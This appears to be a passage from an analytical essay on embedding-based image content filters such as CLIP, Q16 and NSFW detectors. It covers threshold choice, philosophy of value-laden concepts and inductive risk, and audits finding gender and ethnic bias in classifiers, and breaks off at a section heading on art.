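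A classifier can also learn the prompts themselves. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built Q16, a tool to help people document large image datasets. It is named after a question in a standard form for describing datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. They started with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and the same sentence with "negative", and passed them through CLIP's text encoder. Then they kept both encoders fixed and adjusted the two resulting vectors until each lay closer to the right group of example images. Q16 puts a new image in the class of the nearer vector. After the adjustment, the vectors no longer correspond to any particular words.

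The examples came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people rated 2,941 images on a scale from immoral to moral. Schramowski and colleagues counted the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and used the 712 rated above 3.5 as counterexamples. About 60 training images were enough for an accuracy above 90 per cent, and the full training set raised it to 96.3 per cent. Training and testing both excluded the 1,267 images in between. The accuracy figure therefore applies only to images with a fairly clear average rating, although in use Q16 also has to classify middling images as inappropriate or not.

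When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet, they used only images rated below 1.5 as negative examples. They called the result "a conservative but reliable classifier", meaning that it was designed to catch everything that might be inappropriate, even if it flagged a lot of images. It flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million. The largest groups were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), but it also flagged 554 ticks and 397 spiders. Q16 also found swastikas, and images of abused women that an earlier manual survey had missed. The researchers concluded that a person should look through the flagged images. They advised against using the tool to remove specific ones, because it might mainly reflect the moral views of the people who rated the examples.

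Other researchers have since used Q16 to identify unsafe images without that human check. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a method for making image generators safer, and counts an output as unsafe if Q16 flags it. The new method has an average unsafe rate of 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for a rival. This difference of 0.8 points is hard to interpret because Q16 also flags images of spiders.

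### Why a threshold does not carry over

One threshold can't suit every concept, because the ideal score depends on how many times more often a phrase appears with such a picture than with pictures in general. Suppose a developer sets the threshold 0.05 above the cosine of a chance pairing. At a scale of 100, an image crosses it when that ratio exceeds *e*⁵, or about 148. If a word occurs in 1 of every 1,000 captions, the image crosses the threshold when about 15 per cent of the captions for such pictures contain the word. If the word occurs in 1 of every million captions, 1 caption in about 6,700 is enough. Under a single threshold, a common word would therefore have to appear in a far larger share of these captions than a rare one, which is a good reason to give each concept its own threshold, as the Stable Diffusion checker does.

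The kind of image also affects the verdict, because an embedding represents a picture's style and quality as well as its subject. Qu and colleagues found that images from the web and AI-generated images formed separate clusters in CLIP's embedding space. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker's F1 score fell from 0.833 for web images to 0.727 for generated ones, the kind it was built to screen. That drop overstates the problem, because F1 tends to be higher when more of the test images are unsafe, and a larger share of the web images were. But a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.82 on the web images and 0.76 on the generated ones, so the checker was barely better than that on web images and worse on generated ones.

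Another classifier in the same test provides better evidence. Its developers trained it on 800 AI-generated images, and its score rose from 0.692 on web images to 0.815 on generated ones, although the mix of images should have lowered it. The boundary seems to work best on the kind of picture the developers used to set it. The reference labels are also uncertain, because Qu and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47.

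A threshold chosen for one model can be useless for another. SigLIP gives each label its own probability of occurring with the image, but it learned these probabilities from batches in which nearly all combinations of image and text were mismatches. This can put a threshold such as 50 per cent for "nudity" out of reach. With a batch of 32,768, a perfectly trained model would give 50 per cent only if the text were about 32,767 times as frequent beside such images as in general. A word that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 captions can be at most 1,000 times as frequent, which gives a probability of about 3 per cent, so the filter would not block even the most explicit image for that word.

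Trained classifiers are tied to a model in the same way. LAION's detector, which requires embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14, is still an option in NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* documentation, for a tool that cleans training datasets. EmbeddingGemma 2's embeddings also have 768 numbers, so a developer who switched to it and forgot to replace the detector would get no error message. The detector would still return scores between 0 and 1, but they would no longer have anything to do with nudity.

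## In what sense a similarity score is a value judgment

Suppose a site hides a breastfeeding photograph because its embedding is too close to that of "nudity". Someone who calls this a value judgment could mean that the score reflects attitudes people expressed in their captions for similar pictures. They could mean that the developers showed what they care about by screening for nudity and not, say, for cruelty to animals. Or they could mean that whoever set the threshold considered hiding a harmless picture less serious than showing a forbidden one. These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept the claim about thresholds but reject the one about captions.

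### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it describes and evaluates at once. Calling an act bad condemns it but gives almost no idea of what happened, while calling it cruel also conveys that a person or animal suffered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the label comes from Bernard Williams, who described such concepts in 1985 as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world".

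*Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's more exact definition. A concept is thick if people apply it on the basis of facts, if applying it supports conclusions about what is good or what to do, and if people's interests and values guide which things fall under it. The third condition causes the most trouble for a filter. A punch in a boxing ring and a punch in a bar can look much the same, and people who count only one of them as violence do so because of what they think is wrong with violence.

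Philosophers disagree about whether a word's description can be separated from its evaluation. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a plain description can be enough to establish an evaluation. If a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. Critics offer "lewd" as a counterexample. By Foot's reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd and therefore bad in some way, but many people would agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. A defender of Foot can answer that these people are only avoiding a word, like someone who admits that a fruit is a dried plum but won't call it a prune. John McDowell and others go further and argue that the two parts can't be separated, because a person who didn't understand the point of the evaluation couldn't tell which new cases the word fits.

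Some philosophers locate the condemnation in the meaning of "lewd" and others only in how people typically use the word. The claim about captions doesn't depend on which view is right, because contrastive training learns from use. If captioners wrote "lewd" more often beside older dancers than beside younger ones, training would move pictures of older dancers closer to the word, and a filter for "lewd" would block more of them. People's approval or disapproval can enter the embedding space this way whenever it correlates with something visible. Ghate and colleagues found that CLIP models place some groups closer to pleasant words than other groups, which is evidence that this happens. It doesn't follow that the space has a moral order, and the MoralCLIP paper, which introduces a variant trained on moral labels, reports that standard CLIP groups images only loosely by moral category.

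"Sexual", "violent" and "hateful" are thick to different degrees. "Sexual" is mostly descriptive, since a biology teacher and a censor can agree that a picture shows sexual behaviour, and the evaluation comes from the rule about who may see it. "Violent" is more mixed. A storm can be violent without anyone being at fault, but calling a person violent is usually a criticism, and people who approve of a police officer's blow tend to call it "force". "Hateful" is thick on almost any definition, because it both describes hostility towards people and condemns it. It also depends on an attitude that a picture may not show, since a photograph of a swastika could come from a rally or a museum.

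In the 1950s, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". People argue endlessly about how to use these words, and each side has good reasons, so a dictionary can't settle the matter. "Violent" and "hateful" partly fit this description, since people disagree about whether neglect or property damage is violent and whether satire or reclaimed slurs are hateful. The fit isn't exact, because Gallie had in mind achievements that rival groups all want to claim, and hatefulness isn't one. Contested words need different treatment from ambiguous ones. A developer can resolve the ambiguity of "boxer" by typing "a boxer, a type of dog", but replacing "violence" with "violence, including damage to property" takes a side in the dispute over what counts as violence.

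### Who decides what counts

A developer expresses priorities by choosing which concepts a filter checks for. The Stable Diffusion checker apparently covered sexual content but not violence. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) makes a similar argument about the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI models, drawing on the history of IQ tests. Some intelligence researchers tried to avoid arguing about what intelligence is by relying on *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for the shared variation in people's results on many mental tasks. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, just as a developer has to choose a filter's concepts, and researchers have long worried that *g* changes with the set of tests.

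*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) describes three ways researchers can handle a thick concept, using wellbeing as the example. They can redefine it as a technical term and ignore its everyday evaluative meaning. They can make the value judgment themselves and defend it. Or they can settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the people the research affects. Alexandrova and Fabian accept technical definitions for theoretical work far from any application, and judgments by researchers alone where the result would hold under any definition. For work close to policy, they favour the political process, because a measure can give its makers power over other people. They mention British research that linked low life satisfaction to mental illness and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy, which could then become a condition of unemployment benefits.

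Alexandrova and Fabian propose coproduction, in which members of the public contribute experience of their own lives, researchers technical knowledge, and service providers knowledge of how things work in practice, with no group dominating. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to define and measure "thriving". For a nudity filter, breastfeeding mothers, breast cancer patients, moderators and engineers might write the definition together.

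Nobody asked the people who captioned CLIP's training images what a photo site should hide. A developer might still call CLIP democratic, because millions of people's captions determined where it places "nudity". Alexandrova and Fabian discuss a similar defence of life-satisfaction surveys, which some researchers call democratic because respondents judge their lives by their own standards. But nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction was the right thing to measure, or gave them a way to challenge the experts.

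Risjord and colleagues defend a role for impartiality that might seem to conflict with this. Their example is "hypersegregation", a term introduced in 1989 by the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton, who analysed 20 indices of residential segregation and found that they measured five patterns, such as how unevenly a minority is spread across a city and how tightly its neighbourhoods cluster. They called a group hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6 on four of the five. Their views about the harms of segregation influenced this definition, but other researchers needed no view about those harms to apply it to the 2000 census. They found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. Risjord and colleagues conclude that values may shape a definition but should not influence the test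 of whether something meets it, because values are unnecessary if they lead researchers to the more reliable test and harmful if they lead them to a less reliable one.

This argument depends on a definition, which a typed concept prompt doesn't provide. Massey and Denton started with an everyday word, defined it, and then used indices to check whether a city met the definition. A filter for "violence" goes straight from the everyday word to a cosine, so no one has a standard for testing the cosine impartially. Once a written policy sets that standard, people who disagree about violence can still agree on how often the filter departs from the policy. Alexandrova and Fabian are mainly concerned with who should write that policy, so the two positions are largely compatible. They differ over who should choose the test, because Alexandrova and Fabian want the public to have a say in that too.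 Risjord and colleagues seem right that users' values shouldn't decide which encoder follows a definition most accurately. But users may know about failures that engineers would miss, such as a filter that can't read a breast cancer message in Portuguese.

In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) objects that nobody has shown that measures built around different groups' values can pass scientific tests. Early earthquake scales ranked events partly by effects such as "general panic", and seismologists achieved precise measurement only by excluding such concerns from the design. Ohnesorge's standard requires differences between scores to be meaningful, as differences in temperature are. The objection has less force here because a gate only has to rank images and set a cutoff. But it suggests that a community could agree on a good definition of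 hate that no similarity score can match.

### Whether closeness measures the concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the concept it is said to measure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise researchers who calculate a cosine and rename it "novelty", "creativity" or "bias" without checking. They write *c* for the part of an embedding that represents the intended concept and *z* for everything else, such as topic and style. Even if an encoder kept the two parts in separate numbers, the cosine between two embeddings would mix them:

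similarity = (*c₁*·*c₂* + *z₁*·*z₂*) / ( √(‖*c₁*‖² + ‖*z₁*‖²) × √(‖*c₂*‖² + ‖*z₂*‖²) )

Li and colleagues write about texts, but the same arithmetic applies to an image and a phrase. Suppose a developer uses the prompt "a violent brawl in a street", and that in every embedding the part about violence has length 1 and the rest has length 3. In a photograph of a peaceful street party, the violence part points the opposite way from the prompt's and the rest matches perfectly, so the similarity is (−1 + 9) / 10, or 0.8. In a photograph of an assault in a kitchen, the violence part matches perfectly and the rest is at right angles to the prompt's, so the similarity is (1 + 0) / 10, or 0.1. A filter with any threshold between these values would block the party and pass the assault. Even the embedding of the single word "violence" reflects the settings and styles of the pictures that people caption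 with it.

Li and colleagues also give a proof that unsupervised training can't isolate a concept. Suppose that hidden factors generate every document, that one of them is the concept, and that all vary independently along the same bell curve. Plotted together, the factors form a cloud that looks the same from every direction, so a model with rotated axes would predict the same documents even though each of its factors is a mixture of the old ones. Training that only maximises the probability of the documents can't distinguish the rotated model from the original, so a number that a researcher reads as "hate" could be a blend of hate and topic.

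The proof doesn't carry over to trained contrastive models. CLIP learns by matching images with captions and doesn't estimate the probability of documents. More importantly, rotating every image and text embedding in the same way leaves all the cosines between them unchanged. The proof is a good reason not to read any single number in an embedding as "hate", but a filter that compares whole embeddings doesn't rely on that reading. The formula for mixing still applies to such a filter.

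Li and colleagues used sentence embeddings to score short comments for gratitude and compared the scores with labels that people had assigned. Features of a comment's topic explained 78 per cent of the variation in the score, while its length and style explained only about 2 per cent. They treat the overlap with topic as a warning sign, but some overlap is to be expected, because they derived the topic features from the words in the comments and people express gratitude with words such as "thanks". Adding the score to the other features raised the chance of ranking a randomly chosen grateful comment above a randomly chosen other one from 96.6 to 98.3 per cent. The score misjudged a sarcastic comment that thanked someone while calling them ungrateful, and this mistake is more informative than the averages.

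Such checks are uncommon. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts. None fully ruled out that its measure was tracking something irrelevant, and only one convincingly compared its measure with an independent one. For a violence filter, the equivalent checks would be comparing its scores with the decisions of moderators who apply a written definition, and testing whether the scores stay the same when the setting or style changes but the violent act does not. Agreement with human ratings isn't enough by itself. Li and colleagues point out that a toxicity classifier could match them well simply because both the classifier and the raters treat African American English as toxic.

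### When raters disagree

Every test of a filter against human labels depends on who did the labelling. Qu and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about which images were unsafe, but a measure of agreement doesn't show why people disagree. Raters may be careless, which more raters would average out, or groups of people may have different standards for what is unsafe. Li and colleagues cite a growing body of research that treats differences between raters as information about subjectivity and ambiguity, whereas older practice treated them as error.

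Adding more raters doesn't remove systematic disagreement. Suppose 30 per cent of people consistently see a cartoon as hateful, mostly because it mocks a group they belong to, and 70 per cent don't. A majority vote will label it harmless whether the developer asks a hundred people or a million. If the developer recruits mainly from the mocked group, the label could change to hateful. The label depends on who is on the panel as well as what is in the picture, and this affects any filter trained or tested on it.

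An average rating can also hide disagreement. On the scale from immoral to moral that Schramowski and colleagues used for Q16, an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 2 and half chose 4. They left images with middling ratings out of Q16's training and testing, so its high accuracy is little evidence of how it handles pictures that divide people. Those are the pictures for which a platform most needs to know whose judgment it is using.

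### What a threshold implies about costs

Even with a perfect definition and unanimous raters, a filter's classifications will sometimes be uncertain, and somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough, which the evidence alone can't determine. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face the same decision whenever they accept a hypothesis. They should demand far stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

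Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong in such a decision inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) distinguishes between direct and indirect roles for values. Values have no direct role in determining whether a picture is violent, because disapproval of the picture is not evidence that it is violent. They have an indirect role in deciding how much evidence is enough, because that depends on the consequences of error. Douglas also notes that moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and that reducing both requires a more accurate test.

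If the costs of both errors are known, there is an exact rule. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give it for any yes-or-no classifier. Let *p* be the probability that an image breaks the policy, *B* the cost of a false block and *F* the cost of a false pass. Blocking the image has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *pF*. Blocking is the cheaper option when

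*p* > *B* / (*B* + *F*)

If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, the filter should block any image whose probability of breaking the policy is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose an image has a 20 per cent chance of breaking the policy, and a false block counts as one unit of harm. Under the nine-to-one weighting, blocking the image has an expected harm of 0.8 and letting it through has an expected harm of 1.8, so the filter should block it even though it probably complies with the policy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

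The rule requires a probability, and a cosine is not one, so a developer who thinks false passes are nine times as bad as false blocks would be wrong to set a cosine threshold of 0.1. The developer first has to use labelled images to estimate what share of images with a given cosine break the policy. That share also depends on how common forbidden images are among uploads. Suppose a cosine of 0.25 is 20 times as common among forbidden images as among permitted ones. If 3 per cent of uploads are forbidden, an image with that cosine has about a 38 per cent chance of being forbidden, which is above the rule's 10 per cent threshold, so it should be blocked. If only 0.3 per cent are forbidden, the chance is about 6 per cent, and the image should pass. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, stress that nobody can set a threshold properly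 without such base rates, and observe that philosophers writing about inductive risk have mostly ignored them.

Kaivanto and Steel also consider inferring values from a threshold. Stability AI first removed training images that LAION's detector scored above 0.1, and later only those above 0.98. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.1 would suit someone who thought a false pass nine times as bad as a false block, and 0.98 would suit someone who thought a false block 49 times as bad as a false pass. But Stability AI may not have held either view, since the scores may not be accurate probabilities and the company made the change after users complained about the generator. Kaivanto and Steel note that people often set thresholds out of convenience or inertia. A developer who leaves a classifier at the default threshold of 0.5 is acting as if both errors were equally bad,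 perhaps without having thought about it.

The rule also takes the harm of each error as given, and that harm falls on different people. Hiding a breastfeeding photograph mostly harms the mother who posted it, showing an unwanted picture harms viewers, and the company has to deal with complaints from both. A single threshold also treats every false block as equally harmful, although hiding a message about breast cancer symptoms is presumably worse than hiding a holiday snapshot.

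### Who makes the judgment

An embedding is a list of numbers and can't judge anything, and neither can the pass mark in an exam. But the examiners who set the mark made a judgment about students whose papers they hadn't yet read, and an engineer who installs a gate does much the same for pictures that nobody has uploaded yet. Examiners, however, know what a mark of 50 requires of a student, whereas nobody decided how close breastfeeding photographs should lie to "nudity". The captioners were describing other pictures for other purposes. That closeness is therefore not anyone's considered judgment, though the engineer adopts it by acting on the score. Rudner thought that making such decisions unconsciously or haphazardly was worse than making them openly, because it leaves an essential part of the method out of control.

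A model's developer could accept all this and say that only the deployer makes a value judgment. Richard Jeffrey defended a similar division of labour in 1956. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) recounts his example of a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey, who need different levels of confidence that a polio vaccine contains no active virus. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct, which is itself a decision under uncertainty. Jeffrey's division still suits CLIP fairly well, because OpenAI couldn't have known how every future user would weigh a false block against a false pass.

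It suits purpose-built detectors less well. Karaca argues that people who build yes-or-no classifiers have to set the costs of errors during training, because the data don't determine them, and that this requires social value judgments. Others disagree about how far such arguments extend. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, rejects the idea that values enter only through the data and the final decisions. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some of these arguments are too quick, but agrees that putting an algorithm into practice inevitably involves value judgments. With CLIP-style models, the clearest case is the choice of training data. Most of SigLIP 2's training pairs come from English pages, and a site in Brazil that uses the model can change its own threshold but not the training data. Developers can also foresee some uses, especially when a company such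 as Qualcomm advertises a model for content moderation. Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for the predictable consequences of their errors, and a company that recommends a use seems no less responsible.

The remaining objection is that a similarity score only reflects how people use words. Alexandrova and Fabian explain a distinction by the philosopher Ernest Nagel that supports it. A scientist who calls an animal anaemic may be regretting its condition, or may only be reporting that it meets an agreed definition of anaemia. A similarity score might be a report of the second kind, with no approval or disapproval in it, though not a very good one, because there is no agreed definition behind it. But many philosophers accept a principle they trace to David Hume, that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. By that principle, even a perfect report that people often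 write "nudity" beside pictures like the mother's wouldn't establish that a site ought to hide hers. Somebody at the site has to add that such pictures should be hidden, and they do so when they connect the score to a block.

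## What audits find about sexual content

A site that blocks pictures by their closeness to sexual words can make three mistakes. It can sexualise a person, for example by treating an ordinary photograph of a woman eating lunch as sexual. It can also miss sexual content, or treat nudity as sexual, as it does when it hides the breastfeeding photograph. Most audits measure only one of these mistakes, and auditors define "sexual" differently, using a list of words, another classifier's output, or the opinions of a few people. The most detailed audits date from 2021 to 2024 and tested older models, though some of the datasets and filters are still in use. Newer work mainly adds tests of image generators and recent classifiers.

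### Pornography in harmless searches

In 2021 LAION published a search page alongside LAION-400M that ranked images by how close their CLIP embeddings were to that of the user's query. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched for words with no sexual meaning. "Big", "small", "Asian", "Indian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned images from pornographic websites, and some results depicted rape.

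The searches alone couldn't show whether a problem lay in the dataset or in CLIP's ranking, so the researchers also examined the dataset's text. They took every entry whose caption contained a given search word and checked whether its caption or web address also contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a swear word. They compared the matches with the dataset's NSFW flag, which LAION had computed with CLIP.

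| Search word | Entries | Entries with a listed term | Of those, flagged NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 (8.6%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 (9.9%) |

The flag marked 9,327 of the 11,782 matches for "Desi" as "unlikely" and another 2,291 as "unsure". LAION had described the flag as cautious, meaning it should err toward false alarms rather than misses.

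The word list is a crude standard because it includes words with nonsexual uses, such as "hot" and "adult". Birhane and colleagues don't specify whether they matched only whole words. If they didn't, every web address containing "photo" would count, because "photo" contains "hot". The list also misses explicit pictures with innocent captions. A sexual term doesn't prove that the picture is sexual, either. The researchers found harmless pictures with offensive text attached, and if a flag is meant to classify the picture, it is correct to leave those unflagged.

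The 34.1 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much pornography the entries contain, and the figure of 164 doesn't give the flag's miss rate. But the same list matched twice the share of entries for "Desi" as for "Nun", which is hard to explain by the list's crudeness alone, and the searches had already turned up real pornography. The most likely explanation is that pornographic sites label women by ethnicity and family role, so words such as "Desi" and "aunty" would become associated with pornography during training. The finding still matters because LAION-400M remains popular in academic research, as Girrbach and colleagues noted when they annotated it in 2025.

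### Clothing, emotion and occupation

A search shows which pictures lie nearest a word, but a filter must handle any picture a user uploads. To test how CLIP responds to women's clothing, researchers needed photographs that differed in little besides the clothing.

In psychology, sexual objectification means treating someone as a body and disregarding human characteristics such as emotions. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested for a similar pattern in eight versions of OpenAI's CLIP and one OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They used photographs of ten white women, shown from the waist up. Each woman wore a black shirt in some pictures and a black bra in others, and looked angry, sad or happy.

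For each photograph *w*, the researchers calculated how much closer it lay to prompts with an emotion word, such as "angry woman", than to the same prompts without it:

s(*w*) = average cosine with emotion prompts − average cosine with plain prompts

They then compared the two kinds of clothing:

d = (average s for shirts − average s for bras) / standard deviation of s

A positive *d* means that the emotion word fits the women in shirts better, and 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. For strongly expressed anger, *d* ranged from 0.26 to 1.37 and was statistically significant in seven of the nine models. For strongly expressed sadness, it was significant in five. The results for happiness followed no consistent pattern. The bias also affected a captioning program built on CLIP. The program mentioned the women's emotions less than half as often when they wore bras.

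One of the exceptions was ViT-L/14, the encoder behind both the Stable Diffusion checker and LAION's NSFW detector. It had no significant effect for anger or sadness, and for strong happiness the effect was reversed, at −1.08. The cause is also uncertain, because people who caption a picture of someone in a bra may mention the bra and leave out the mood, whether the wearer is a woman or a man. Wolfe and colleagues had no matching photographs of men, so they couldn't test whether the effect is specific to women.

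A second experiment also included men. The researchers collected 20 non-sexual photographs each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, and compared prompts such as "person to kiss" and "person to have sex with" against the names of the professions. The women's pictures were more strongly associated with the sexual prompts than the men's were, and the difference was significant in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. ViT-L/14 showed the difference this time, with effects of 1.11 for medicine and 0.68 for business.

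These results measure relative closeness, but a filter with a threshold depends on absolute closeness. Suppose a female executive's photograph has a cosine of 0.18 with the sexual prompts and 0.24 with the business ones, and a male executive's has 0.18 and 0.26. On this test, the woman's picture would lean more towards sex than the man's, although a filter for the sexual prompts would treat them alike. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the gap, so a *d* of 1.2 could reflect a cosine difference too small to push any picture over a threshold. The experiment is good evidence of a skew in how CLIP places men and women, but it doesn't show how many women's photographs a filter would block.

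### Working backwards from a phrase

Wolfe and colleagues also tested two image generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion. VQGAN-CLIP starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to increase its cosine similarity to the prompt, so its output gives some idea of which images CLIP places near a phrase. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. The prompts gave only an age, from 12 to 18, and "girl" or "boy". A classifier that doesn't use CLIP rated 73 per cent of VQGAN-CLIP's images for "a 17 year old girl" as sexualised. For Stable Diffusion, the highest rate for girls was 42 per cent, at ages 14 and 18. The rate for boys never exceeded 9 per cent with either generator.

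These results depend on what the classifier counted as sexual, and it might have been biased against female bodies. To check, two researchers rated the VQGAN-CLIP images for age 18 themselves. They judged 75 and 88 per cent of the female images to be sexualised, compared with the classifier's 47 per cent. For the male images, their figures were 9 and 12 per cent, compared with the classifier's 3 per cent. The classifier had therefore understated the problem at that age. For ethical reasons, nobody looked at the images for younger ages, so those figures depend on the classifier alone.

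VQGAN-CLIP's output also depends on its image generator, which was trained on other data. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) used no generator in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 3,400 steps to bring the image's embedding closer to a prompt's. At each step they also randomly shifted, rescaled and recoloured the image, to favour pictures that still matched the prompt after such changes. This procedure, called model inversion, produced recognisable portraits from celebrities' names.

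In one audit, researchers made 100 images for each of nine names and counted how many Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged. With OpenAI's CLIP, the average was 66 for the five women and 14 for the four men, though counts for individual women ranged from 9 to 94. Two models with the same architecture but different training data gave lower averages for women. The model trained on LAION-400M averaged 37 for women and 11 for men, and the one trained on LAION-2B averaged 17 for women and about 11 for men. These differences are consistent with the idea that training captions determine where a name lies in the embedding space, but nine names are too few to conclude much about women and men in general.

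The checker's flags are also weak evidence here, because the checker itself uses CLIP embeddings. If optimisation pushes an image into an unusual part of one CLIP model's embedding space, a checker built on another may flag it for reasons a person wouldn't recognise. Results for the prompt "A beautiful landscape" suggest that this is a real possibility. The checker flagged its images in three separate attempts. The words nearest the prompt were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", while those nearest the finished image included slurs and sexual insults. An image can thus have a high similarity to a harmless phrase and to obscene words at once. Kazemi and colleagues caution that this may not happen when people use CLIP to score existing pictures, as they ordinarily do.

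### Ordinary photographs of women and men

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three content-filtering classifiers on existing photographs that they assumed had no NSFW content, so they counted every flag as a false block. Their main test used 11,106 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images from which Google's team had already removed pictures that set off a pornography detector. The researchers sorted the pictures by people's perceived gender, skin tone and age, and added 11,685 pictures without people as a comparison.

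| Classifier | CLIP features | Women flagged | Men flagged | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Pictures without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | Yes | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% | 1 of 11,685 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | Yes | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 131 of 11,685 |
| NSFW-CNN | No | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 10 of 11,685 |

LAION's detector flagged pictures of women about 28 times as often as pictures of men. Most of these pictures showed women doing everyday things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the score centred on women's faces, in one case on a clothed woman's face even though a man with far more bare skin stood beside her. Some of the flagged pictures had what Leu and colleagues call a more sexually explicit tone, so a strict moderator might agree with a few of the flags. But that couldn't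 explain the whole gap, because on MSCOCO, a tamer collection of everyday scenes, the detector still flagged 5.1 per cent of pictures of women and 0.8 per cent of pictures of men.

LAION's detector has a gender gap of 18 points, while the Stable Diffusion checker, which uses the same CLIP encoder, has a gap of 1.4 points and none on MSCOCO. The embeddings therefore can't be the only source of the bias in LAION's detector. The detector learned from about 242,000 examples, and if most of the unsafe ones showed women, it could have learned to treat a female face as a sign of unsafe content. The checker instead compares images with fixed concepts, and it was the only one of the three classifiers that mistakenly flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

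The skin-tone results and the LAION-400M searches, where "Nigerian" and "Black woman" led to pornography, can both be right because the two audits measured different things. Pornography can be the nearest content to a word even if most pictures of the people the word describes are not close to it. The skin-tone results are also less certain, because only 1,048 pictures showed darker-skinned people. The 1.9 per cent for LAION's detector is about 20 pictures, and the 0.1 per cent for NSFW-CNN is one.

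LAION's detector did worst on people aged 15 to 29, flagging 12.3 per cent of their pictures, and flagged only 1.2 per cent of children's pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 9.1 per cent of children's pictures, more than for any other age group. Many of the children whom the three classifiers flagged were babies wearing only nappies or nothing, which suggests that the classifiers treated bare skin as sexual. A breastfeeding photograph often shows a bare baby with a woman's face and breast, so the classifiers might well flag it too, but Leu and colleagues didn't report results for breastfeeding or medical pictures separately.

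Biased classifiers also make it harder to study sexualisation in newer image generators. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined images from CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and their output. The site had rated 85.4 per cent of the images of women and 73.7 per cent of those of men as NSFW. Users may make more sexual images of women, but the study also cites Leu and colleagues' finding that classifiers over-flag women, so any automated part of the rating could have widened the gap. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which examines sexualisation by reward models, uses an NSFW classifier and also measures exposed body skin as a share of the visible person. If the skin measure rises too, a classifier bias towards female faces can't fully explain the result.

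Using human raters avoids having one classifier judge another's work, though raters bring their own standards. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated generated images of women and men. Images from prompts with negative descriptions got higher NSFW ratings for both genders, while images of women from neutral prompts got lower ones. This doesn't fit the idea that generators sexualise women whenever a prompt leaves room for it. A newer generator isn't necessarily more neutral. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared 26,400 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. In the newer version, women's faces from neutral prompts lay closer in CLIP's space to faces generated as "attractive" than to those generated as "unattractive", while men's lay closer to the "unattractive" ones. The default for women had moved towards attractiveness, though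 that isn't the same as sexual content.

### Art as a test of context

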